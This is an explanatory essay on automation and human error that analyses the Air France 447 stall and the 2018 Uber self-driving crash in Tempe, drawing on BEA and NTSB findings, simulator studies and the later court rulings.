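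The pilots could not leave the controls alone for long. They had just selected a slightly lower speed because of the turbulence, so the engines were at 84 percent of their rated fan speed when the autothrust disconnected, and level flight needed about 95 percent. The pilots had to add some thrust and keep the wings roughly level, but they did not have to do either instantly.

The written procedure also began simply. If a false speed reading endangered the flight, the pilots were to switch off the autopilot, flight director and autothrust from memory, then set a fixed pitch and thrust. For cruise, the pitch was 5 degrees, compared with about 2.5 before the failure. These settings were meant to keep the aircraft safe while the pilots looked up more exact ones for level flight. They work because an aircraft at a given weight, altitude, pitch and thrust settles at a predictable speed, so a pilot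 can manage for a while without an airspeed indicator.

Air France had split Airbus's procedure into an emergency manoeuvre, for cases where the false readings dangerously affected the flight, and a checklist for less urgent cases. Pilots who went straight to the checklist got no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. Pilots had practised the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude and usually associated it with the danger of hitting the ground, so at 35,000 feet they could easily think it did not apply.

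The co-pilots called for neither part of the procedure. That was a mistake, but it doesn't explain the accident by itself, because the BEA found no sign that any crew in its thirteen comparison flights had carried out the procedure either. Flight 447 differed from those flights in how far and how long it climbed.

The climb was dangerous because the aircraft lost speed as it gained height. If thrust only balances drag, v²/2 + gh stays constant, where v is speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is height. An aircraft moving at 240 metres a second therefore slows to about 214 after climbing 2,000 feet. Flight 447 lost more speed than this because it also had too little thrust at first. At high altitude, it had only a small speed margin above the stall. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in angle of attack sets off the stall warning.

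### Why the flying pilot pulled back

The flying pilot may well have first raised the nose because the aircraft appeared to be sinking below its assigned level. The nose had dipped by about 2 degrees just before the autopilot disconnected, and his display then falsely showed a loss of altitude. He pulled up too strongly, which the BEA attributes to startle, stress and a lack of practice at high altitude. The crew of a Brazilian A330 also pulled up sharply when their probes iced over in 2003, but they kept control.

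It is much harder to explain why he kept the nose up. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the pull as an inadvertent by-product of levelling the wings. The BEA is less certain. It found that his seat was properly adjusted, and that during a check before take-off he had moved the stick sideways without also pulling it back. This makes a purely physical slip less likely, though a calm check is weak evidence about what he did when frightened.

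The flying pilot may instead have begun, more or less consciously, a climb he already had in mind when the autopilot disconnected. He had been worried about the storms for more than half an hour and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the cloud. The captain neither agreed nor gave him another plan. This explanation fits his earlier remarks and the direction of the pull, but it fits less well with his agreeing to descend when the monitoring pilot told him to. The BEA lists it alongside others, including his concentration on the roll and the attraction of the clear sky above, and does not choose between them.

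Darkness mattered more than turbulence. With no visible horizon, both men had to judge the aircraft's attitude from their instruments, and the monitoring pilot could not easily see how his colleague was moving the stick on the far side of the cockpit. The turbulence was light by the international definition and eased after about 25 seconds. It probably did more harm by making the flying pilot anxious beforehand than by moving the aircraft.

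#### Training for a different failure

All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the six months before the accident, the flying pilot in February 2009. But they knew the scenario in advance and it produced no failure messages, whereas the real failure came without warning and produced a series of messages with no obvious connection to one another. The BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a summary published before the final report, found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in the unreliable airspeed procedure or in manual flying.

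Air France's manual devoted 38 pages to the physics of flight at high altitude, but reading about it is no match for practice. Airline pilots normally leave the cruise to the autopilot, so the co-pilots had little chance to learn how gently the aircraft needs handling there. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues found that pilots who used automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well, while their retention of the cognitive skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. But pilots can't retain skills they never learned, which was Bainbridge's worry about operators who had never worked by hand.

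#### A crew without its captain

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when a small correction would no longer have been enough. Although waiting until the plane had crossed the storm belt would have delayed his rest by only about fifteen minutes, he rested at the point in the flight when most Air France captains did, and the BEA considered his decision understandable.

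The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge. But the monitoring pilot, who also had a management job at the airline's operations centre, soon began to lead. Neither man formally acknowledged the change. The airline's training did not systematically prepare co-pilots to stand in for a captain.

The BEA's 2011 summary found no explicit sharing of tasks between the co-pilots, but its final report considers their first division of work well defined, with one flying and the other dealing with the failure. This division broke down within seconds because the monitoring pilot was too busy reading messages to watch the flight path. When he noticed the climb, he told his colleague to descend but gave no target pitch or altitude, and he went back to the failure once the nose began to come down. If the captain had been in the cockpit, he might have noticed that the aircraft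 was still climbing.

### Surprise in simulator experiments

An experiment can compare how the same pilots perform with and without warning, which an accident cannot show. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams made this comparison in a 2013 study, which *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes for general readers. They gave 18 experienced Boeing 747 pilots familiar emergencies, some as rehearsed and some unexpectedly. In the rehearsed emergencies, the pilots met accepted standards and responded similarly to one another. When the emergencies were unexpected, they reacted more slowly and had trouble applying what they had learned. Aviation Week's *NASA: Airline Pilot Training Regimen May Be Too Predictable* presents the results as a hint that regular simulator sessions do not teach pilots to handle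 unexpected problems.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, noted that the NASA team had not reported checking whether its pilots were surprised, and designed a more tightly controlled test with 20 airline pilots averaging about 7,000 flying hours. The pilots first practised recovering from stalls and other upsets. Each then faced the same stall in two trials, whose order varied. In one trial, the researchers told the pilots that the stall would happen at a landmark. In the other, they led the pilots to believe that a separate experiment on disorientation had begun, and asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall started.

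| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Pilots who began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pilots who reduced the wing's load sufficiently | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average loss of altitude | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

The slower response is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sickness scale was beside the throttles and drew the pilots' eyes away from the displays. The change in what they did first is more convincing. Lowering the nose is essential to recovering from a stall, and they had all practised it that day. To be counted as lowering the nose first, they also had to avoid strong sideways corrections at the same moment, so some of those who failed were levelling the wings too early. The flying pilot on flight 447 also concentrated on roll when pitch mattered more.

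All 20 pilots recovered both times, so surprise alone did not cause a loss of control. But they had practised minutes earlier and reported no significant increase in anxiety, whereas the co-pilots of flight 447 had practised months earlier, in different conditions, and had good reason to be afraid.

A newer experiment, reported in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023), compared eight airline pilots with eight test pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator and was not meant to repeat the earlier studies. Both groups took about 4 to 6 seconds to respond when an alarm identified the problem, as with wind shear or a jammed stabiliser. When all the pitot probes became blocked during the climb, the pilots had to recognise the fault themselves. The airline pilots took an average of 42.6 seconds to level the aircraft, and the test pilots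 took 23.4 seconds.

Part of that extra time went on the manoeuvre, since levelling an aircraft takes longer than pressing a button or pushing the throttles forward. The test pilots' greater experience of abnormal flight probably also explains some of the gap between the groups. Still, the airline pilots' average is uncomfortably close to the 46 seconds available on flight 447, even though the pilots in the study were flying at about 5,000 feet with an instructor beside them.

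## Air France 447: why the crew did not recognise the stall

The continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51, and the aircraft hit the sea 3 minutes and 37 seconds later. To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose and accept a loss of height, which student pilots learn in their first few hours of training. The crew of flight 447 mostly kept the nose up, and none of the three pilots mentioned the warning.

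### How a wing stalls

A wing's lift depends on its speed and on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air. A hand held out of a car window works in much the same way. Tilting it up a little makes it rise, but if it tilts too far, the air mostly pushes it backwards. For a wing,

lift = ½ρv²SC

where ρ and v are again the air density and speed, S is the area of the wing and C is a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack up to a maximum. Beyond that maximum, a larger angle gives less lift, and the wing has stalled.

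An aircraft that slows down needs a larger lift coefficient to stay level. Flight 447 slowed from about 275 knots before the failure to 185 knots at the top of its climb, so its wing needed a lift coefficient (275/185)² ≈ 2.2 times as large. The BEA found that the aircraft had climbed too high for its wing to support it at that speed.

Pitch is the angle of the nose above the horizon. In level flight, it almost equals the angle of attack. But if an aircraft falls with its nose up, the air meets the wing from below, and the angle of attack is much larger than the pitch. At the end of the recording, flight 447's nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, but the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

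| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:51 | The continuous stall warning begins, at an angle of attack of about 6 degrees | The flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| 2:10:54 | Vibration becomes audible in the cockpit and lasts about two minutes | |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots. The climb peaks at about 38,000 feet, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees | The flying pilot keeps raising the nose |
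| 2:11:37 | The aircraft is falling and rolling left | The monitoring pilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost at once |
| 2:11:42 | The aircraft passes 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The angle of attack exceeds 40 degrees | The captain returns |
| 2:11:45 | The stall warning stops | |
| 2:12:02 | The engines are at idle | The flying pilot says "I have no more displays" |
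| About 2:12:17 | Airspeed readings return, and so does the stall warning | The flying pilot lowers the nose |
| 2:13:32 | The aircraft approaches 10,000 feet | The flying pilot remarks on the altitude. About 15 seconds later, both co-pilots move their sticks at once |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

### Fifty-four seconds of warning

The stall warning was a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a sound like a cricket. It can be heard for 54 seconds on the cockpit recording, but the recording can't show whether the pilots took it in. The BEA cites experiments in which people with a heavy workload missed alarms, and others in which people favoured what they saw when it conflicted with what they heard. The altitude alert added to the noise.

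The flying pilot probably noticed the stall warning, because he responded with full thrust. The procedure at the time also called for reducing the angle of attack, which he did not do. He had practised the approach to a stall only at low altitude, where engines have much more thrust to spare. A few seconds later he asked, "I'm in TOGA, right?", meaning the full-thrust setting. The BEA thinks he may have been unsure whether he had selected it, or may not have understood why it was not working.

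He also had reasons to distrust the warning. The two brief warnings just after the autopilot disconnected were genuine, but they may have seemed like glitches. The computers use the aircraft's speed to calculate the angle of attack that sets off the warning, and the false low speeds raised this threshold to about 10 degrees, far above the actual angle. This cut short the first warning, which the BEA calculated should have lasted about five seconds.

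The BEA compared statements from crews in seventeen similar events and found that many had considered the stall warning inconsistent with their situation. In cruise, turbulence can set it off briefly once the normal protections are lost, even if the aircraft is in little danger. But when the warning sounded on a Brazilian A330 whose probes had iced over in 2003, the crew pushed the nose down strongly, so the warning could still prompt the right response from startled pilots.

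### A warning that stopped as the stall deepened

Sensors on the fuselage measure the angle of attack but need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. To prevent false alarms, the computers treated the angle as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, which disabled the stall warning.

As the aircraft fell, air met it at such a steep angle that the speed probes read far too low. The measured speeds dropped below the limit for valid angle-of-attack readings, so the stall warning stopped even though the angle of attack was over 40 degrees. After that, lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while raising the nose could stop it. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that he should pull back.

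The stall warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45. The flying pilot reacted to at least two of these restarts by raising the nose. This fits the idea that the warning misled him, but he had also raised the nose while it was sounding continuously, so his later reactions are weak evidence of what he was thinking.

The BEA concluded that the stall warning's starts and stops could have made it considerably harder for the captain to analyse the situation. It also thought that recovery was doubtless already impossible by then. The 60-knot rule therefore explains the confusion in the last minutes better than it explains the stall, which developed while the warning was working.

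### Bars that pointed upwards

The flight director's bars, now in their climbing mode, had returned four seconds before the continuous stall warning began. They stayed on both displays until 2:11:40, so for most of the warning's 54 seconds the pilots heard a voice warning of a stall while a green bar in the middle of the display indicated that the nose should stay up. The autopilot and autothrust stayed off unless a pilot re-engaged them, but the bars had reappeared by themselves, which suggested that they were valid again.

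According to the BEA, the flying pilot probably tried to follow the horizontal bar, perhaps believing it would keep him at cruise altitude. Its reconstruction shows the aircraft's pitch close to the bar and on average slightly above it. The bar could have led him to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, which is also the figure in the stall-warning procedure for take-off. If he remembered that figure, the bar would have seemed to confirm it.

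This evidence suggests that the pilot may have been following the flight director bar, but he could have flown close to it without following it. He had made his first large nose-up movements while the bars were missing, so they can't explain how the climb began. The BEA questioned whether flight directors should return automatically after disappearing.

### No display of the angle of attack

The computers triggered the stall warning based on the angle of attack, which no instrument showed to the pilots. In alternate law, a red and black strip on the speed scale normally marks the speed at which the warning will sound. On flight 447, the strip was missing because the flight control computers had rejected the airspeed data. A general warning light came on, but it also accompanies many other emergencies. The BEA concluded that the spoken stall warning was the only unambiguous sign of a stall,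 and that it was probably not noticeable enough on an aircraft that relies so heavily on visual displays.

The pilots could still have worked out that the aircraft had stalled. The nose was 15 degrees up and the engines were near full power, which should make an aircraft climb, but it was losing 10,000 feet a minute. Airbus lists difficulty in controlling roll and an inability to slow the descent among the signs of a stall, and the crew experienced both. But they had to combine several readings to recognise the stall, whereas with an angle-of-attack display they would have needed only one.

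The pilots had also begun to distrust their instruments. For about half a minute before the captain returned, all three airspeed displays worked and showed a speed far below normal cruise. At 2:12:02, after the readings had failed again, the monitoring pilot said "we have no valid indications". The altimeters still showed the aircraft descending, and the flying pilot later read the altitude from them, so the remark seems to reflect lost confidence more than missing data.

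### Shaking and the fear of overspeed

Air separating from a stalling wing shakes the aircraft, which pilots call buffet. On Flight 447, the buffet probably began two or three seconds after the continuous stall warning started. Test pilots later flew an A330 in similar conditions and found that, at an angle of attack of about 10 degrees, the shaking was strong enough to deter them from increasing it further. Flight 447 reached that angle six seconds after the warning began.

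Pilots associate shaking with flying too fast as well as with a stall. Their theoretical training gave the "high-speed stall" as much weight as the ordinary stall, although the A330 had never reached a high-speed buffet limit even in test flights. In cruise, the speed scale shows the upper limit about 10 knots above the current speed, while the lower limit is 30 knots below and barely visible. One of the failure messages gave a maximum speed but no minimum. At a training symposium in December 2008, six months before the accident, Airbus had warned airlines that pilots could confuse a low-speed stall with high-speed buffet.

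The flying pilot seems to have mistakenly believed, at least part of the time, that the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced thrust just before the continuous stall warning began. Fifty-one seconds into the warning, he said he had the impression of speed, then moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, panels that increase drag. An arrow on his display that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead may have supported this impression. When a blocked probe cleared, the sudden rise in measured speed looked like acceleration. But the arrow soon began to indicate deceleration, so it does not explain his later actions well.

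The BEA concluded that the pilot flying was responding to overspeed and stall at once. He raised the nose and reduced thrust as if the aircraft were too fast, and applied full thrust as if it were stalling.

### Sticks that moved separately

On many airliners, a mechanical link makes both pilots' controls move together. The A330's sidesticks have no such link, so when the flying pilot pulled back, the monitoring pilot's stick stayed still. The BEA noted that pilots cannot easily see each other's stick inputs. The monitoring pilot could feel the shaking and see the pitch on his display, but he had no direct sign that his colleague was holding the nose up.

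At 2:11:37, just after the flying pilot said he had no control of the plane, the monitoring pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority over the other stick. He moved his own stick fully left, which addressed neither the pitch nor the stall. The flying pilot took priority back without saying anything. The BEA could not explain why, but considered it a sign that the division of tasks had broken down.

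Linked sticks might have alerted the monitoring pilot that the other pilot was constantly pulling back, but he would still have had to recognise that this was wrong. The display already showed that the nose was too high, but the BEA says he was focused first on calling the captain and then on keeping the wings level and checking the thrust.

### The captain's return

The captain returned to the cockpit about 52 seconds after the continuous stall warning began. He had almost certainly heard it on his way, and he probably noticed the shaking and the steep angle of the floor, but he mentioned none of them. Within about three seconds of his return, the warning stopped and all the recorded airspeeds became invalid.

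When the captain returned, the aircraft was close to the altitude at which he had left it, although it had climbed 3,000 feet and fallen back in his absence. The monitoring pilot told him that they had lost control, did not understand the situation and had "tried everything". To learn more, he would have had to question two frightened pilots less than three minutes before impact.

At Three Mile Island, a question from someone outside the original crew may have led operators to close the block valve. The Air France captain also came to the problem late, but he had missed the most useful evidence, including the climb and the loss of speed. His later comments suggest that he used pitch and thrust to judge the flight path. This works in normal flight, but a stalled aircraft can descend with its nose raised and plenty of thrust. The BEA thought that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful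 crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

### How pilots lose track of modes

The flight director's bars looked the same whether they were guiding the pilots to hold an altitude or to climb. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied this kind of problem in the automated cockpits of the time in a report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They define a mode error as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. They consider it a joint breakdown of person and machine, because it requires both that the person has lost track of the mode and that the same action or indication means different things in different modes.

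Early research on mode errors mostly concerned simple devices such as word processors, which changed modes only when the user did something. An aircraft's automation can change modes by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or when the automation has to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots need *mode awareness*, the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

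A simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots shows that mode awareness can fail in different ways, one of which is not knowing which mode is active. During an aborted take-off, 65 percent of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had simply followed the standard procedure.

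Pilots can also know which mode the automation is in without knowing what that mode does. In a simulator study, about half the pilots did not know how the automation would respond when it lost the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots in the study could explain a mode afterwards but had failed to use that knowledge during the simulated flight. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge.

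A third possibility is that the pilot does not notice a change. Sarter and Woods illustrate this with a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection switched the automation to a mode that idled the engines and maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

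The switch to alternate law and the flight director's change from holding altitude to climbing were both important mode changes on flight 447, but the evidence for mode confusion is different for each.

| Possible failure | Alternate law | Flight director |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing the change | The monitoring pilot noticed it and said "alternate law". The recordings do not show whether the flying pilot took this in | Neither pilot read out the new mode, which fits a missed change but does not prove one |
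| Not knowing which mode was active | The monitoring pilot knew its name. The flying pilot may not have | The flying pilot agreed to descend while the bars called for a climb, so he may have thought they were still holding the altitude. This is conjecture |
| Not knowing what the mode did | The flying pilot may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. The BEA raises this as a possibility | The recordings give no direct evidence |

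The recordings show that the flight director mode and the control law both changed, and that one pilot recognised the change to alternate law. Anything else about what the pilots believed has to be inferred from what they left unsaid and how they moved the stick. The flying pilot was probably confused about the flight director's mode, because his actions fit the bars and he never mentioned the new mode. The evidence that he was confused about alternate law is weaker. His behaviour fits a belief that the aircraft could not stall, but he may instead have feared overspeed or been too overloaded to hold any clear belief.

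The stall warning was similarly ambiguous. Silence normally meant that the wing was not stalling, but below 60 knots it meant only that the computers had stopped checking for a stall. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots which was the case. The water gauge at Three Mile Island likewise gave the same indication in two very different conditions.

Sarter and Woods attribute poor mode awareness to faulty mental models and unclear displays, and they hold designers responsible for both. The alternate law messages support part of this criticism. They indicated that protections were lost but not which ones, although one was still working, and no message identified which version of alternate law was active. But better mode displays might not have saved flight 447, because the crew also failed to act on an explicit "stall" warning.

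### Who was responsible

The BEA summarised the accident as a sequence of six events. The first was the temporary disagreement between the measured airspeeds, and the other five concerned the crew:

- They made inappropriate control inputs.
- They did not connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure.
- They noticed the departure from the flight path late and corrected it too little.
- They did not recognise the approach to the stall.
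- They did not diagnose the stall itself.

According to the BEA's analysis, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators all knew about earlier cases of iced probes. They considered the risk under control because a procedure for unreliable airspeed existed and none of the known events had led to a serious departure from the flight path. They overlooked that crews had repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

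Airbus and Air France went on trial in France for involuntary manslaughter. Newsday (2026) reports that Air France was accused of failing to provide training for iced speed probes despite knowing the risk. Airbus was accused of doing too little to warn airlines and crews urgently about faults in the probes or to ensure suitable training. Both companies denied the charges.

A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that the companies had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. Prosecutors appealed. On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeals court overturned the acquittal, convicted both companies and held them solely culpable for the crash. It fined each €225,000, the maximum.

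The dispute was largely about causation. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) explains that proving manslaughter required showing that negligence had caused the crash. The BEA had considered the related question of whether another crew would have behaved in the same way. It thought others might well have ignored the first brief stall warnings, and it found that other crews had also missed the airspeed procedure. These findings support the case against the companies. But the BEA could not fully explain why the pilot flying kept the nose up, and none of the crews in its comparison flights lost control. Both points make it harder to attribute the whole accident to training and equipment.

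The appeals court was deciding criminal responsibility, so its ruling does not mean the pilots made no mistakes. France's National Union of Airline Pilots welcomed the verdict and said it would be "unacceptable" to blame only the pilots without considering the systemic failures. Daniele Lamy, president of a French victims' association, said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

Airbus and Air France both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus said the decision contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and the 2023 acquittal, although Insurance Journal reports that prosecutors had asked for the maximum fine at the appeal trial. Air France said two earlier decisions had ruled out its criminal liability, and acknowledged that a further appeal would prolong the case for the families. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the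 families, said a second full retrial is possible if the Court of Cassation faults the verdict. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

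## Tempe: a distracted test driver and a car that relied on her

The pilots of flight 447 had to make sense of many conflicting signs. In Tempe, the test car's operator only had to notice a woman crossing the road, but the operator was looking down.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It came out from under a highway overpass onto a straight stretch of North Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on, and four signs on the median prohibited crossing where she was. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and Herzberg's daughter told Wired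 (*‘I’m the Operator’*, 2022) that she and her mother had often crossed there.

### The last six seconds

The table shows the car's log alongside the operator's movements, as the NTSB reconstructed them. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light, and "other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
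| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. Label: vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her. Label: other. Prediction: stationary | |
| 4.2 | Label: vehicle. Prediction: stationary | |
| 3.9 | Label: vehicle. Prediction: moving along the next lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternates several times between vehicle and other | |
| 2.6 | Label: bicycle. Prediction: stationary | |
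| 2.5 | Label: bicycle. Prediction: moving along the next lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | Label: other. She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Label: bicycle. She is fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. The software registers an emergency and holds back the brakes | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | |
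| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left, which switches the driving system off |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The car slowed by a few miles an hour in these seconds, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. It did not respond to Herzberg, or give Vasquez any sign that something was wrong, until a fifth of a second before impact.

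### Why the software never predicted her path

To avoid people, a self-driving car has to estimate where they will be in a few seconds. According to the NTSB investigation's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software based this estimate on an object's tracking history, a record of where it had been, and on a goal that depended on how the software had labeled the object. For example, the software assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

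Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and treated the object as if it had just appeared. That left it with a single position, which isn't enough to calculate speed or direction.

The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it assumed that they would stay where they were. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" on Herzberg for a few tenths of a second, it predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. Its predictions therefore switched between her standing still and her traveling up the road, while she was walking across it.

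She was walking briskly in an almost straight line. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors review of the crash, estimates that she covered about 35 feet in the 5.6 seconds, an average of 6.3 feet a second. Software that had kept her earlier positions could probably have predicted, several seconds before impact, that she would enter the car's lane, even without identifying what she was.

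Accounts differ slightly on how the missing crosswalk affected the software. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not label anything a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB report supports this. However, the report also explains that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing. It might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed if it kept the label "pedestrian" throughout, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

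Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this, and operators, including Vasquez, told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the company had left this hazard out of its software, which can be acceptable in a prototype as long as the operator reliably makes up for the gap.

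### One second without brakes

Uber's software registered an emergency when preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It then began what Uber called *action suppression*, holding back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over.

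If the hazard was still there after the second had passed, the car braked up to the limits only if that would prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, because a car that often stops without cause is clearly at risk of being hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

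The car did not alert the operator when action suppression began. IEEE Spectrum reported that it did, but the NTSB found that the alert came only after the one-second suppression ended. Uber was relying on the operator to act during that second without telling her it had started. The missing alert probably made little difference in this crash, though, because Vasquez looked up on her own about 0.2 seconds after the suppression began.

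The second in which the software suppressed braking may also have mattered less than it seems. The software let deceleration increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. On a rough calculation, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg about 8 mph more slowly. That could have made her injuries less severe, but the software had already lost about four seconds in which the car could have stopped or steered around her.

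### Where Vasquez was looking

The NTSB timed Vasquez's glances using video from the camera facing her. The car spent 39 minutes on public roads that night and was moving for 31.5 of them. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time it was moving, or nearly eleven minutes. Her longest unbroken look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

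In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The five-second glance before the crash was therefore not unusual for her that evening. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment while the car was moving, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that she was looking down.

Before setting off, Vasquez put a phone at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Hulu's records showed that her personal phone streamed an episode of *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. The NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

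Her later defence, as Green presents it, is that she was only listening to the show and was looking at a different phone to follow Slack, the messaging app that Uber's managers used to contact operators. Nobody can refute this from the video alone, because it shows her eyes but not the screen. IEEE Spectrum notes that she sometimes sang during the trip, which fits either listening or watching.

There are stronger reasons to doubt her account, however. She first told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been attending to the car's tablet. Uber also banned phone use at the wheel, and the NTSB's list of an operator's duties includes tagging events on the tablet but not reading messages. If Uber expected her to follow Slack while the car was moving, the company would deserve more of the blame, though she would still have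 been looking away from the road.

#### Seventy-three laps

According to the NTSB, Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Wired includes the two laps from the night of the crash in that number, which would leave 71 earlier ones. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance bonus in late 2017. Investigators found no sign that alcohol, drugs or tiredness had affected her. The car had signaled her to take over once earlier in the trip, and she did so within seconds.

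The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, wrote that she looked at a phone 23 times in three minutes because she had made the same trip 73 times without trouble.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. If complacency had grown with experience, her glances should have become longer or more frequent over those months. Her supervisor did not report reviewing any video of her, and the NTSB's report gives glance data only for the last trip, so nobody has shown that her glances changed this way. She also seems to have started the show at about the time she entered the public road, which looks more like a plan for the evening than a gradual loss of attention. Complacency explains well why the plan seemed safe to her, but less well why she broke a rule she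 knew.

Other people in the same job also found it hard to keep their eyes on the road. Adam Caplinger, an Uber operator in Pittsburgh, told Wired that he had photographed something at a red light on his first day alone in a car, and reported himself. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had started moving. He did not remember doing so. Flavio Beltran, who had designed a poster warning Uber's operators not to use their phones, lost his job for photographing a plane's trail. In 2013 Google let employees commute in self-driving prototypes on condition that they watched the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

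Beltran did not accept that his lapse was much like Vasquez's, and taking one photograph is different from spending a third of a drive looking down. These stories show that ordinary, willing employees lose focus on the task, but not that most of them would have been as inattentive as she was.

### How she became the only safeguard

The Volvo's factory-installed system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn of a collision and brake automatically. It switched off whenever Uber's driving system was on. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved these problems after the crash. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced, and Volvo's later simulations suggested that the factory system would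 usually have prevented this crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. The driver watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat followed the software on a laptop and noted anything unusual. According to Wired, the driver was supposed to call out what was ahead, such as a cyclist or a stop sign, and the colleague was supposed to confirm that the system had detected it.

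Besides adding a second observer, this routine gave the driver a reason to keep looking at the road and talking about it, which is more active than waiting for something to go wrong. It also let the two of them find out whether the car had detected a particular pedestrian. An operator working alone had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement. Even if Vasquez had seen Herzberg early, she would have had to judge whether the car was about to brake, and Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

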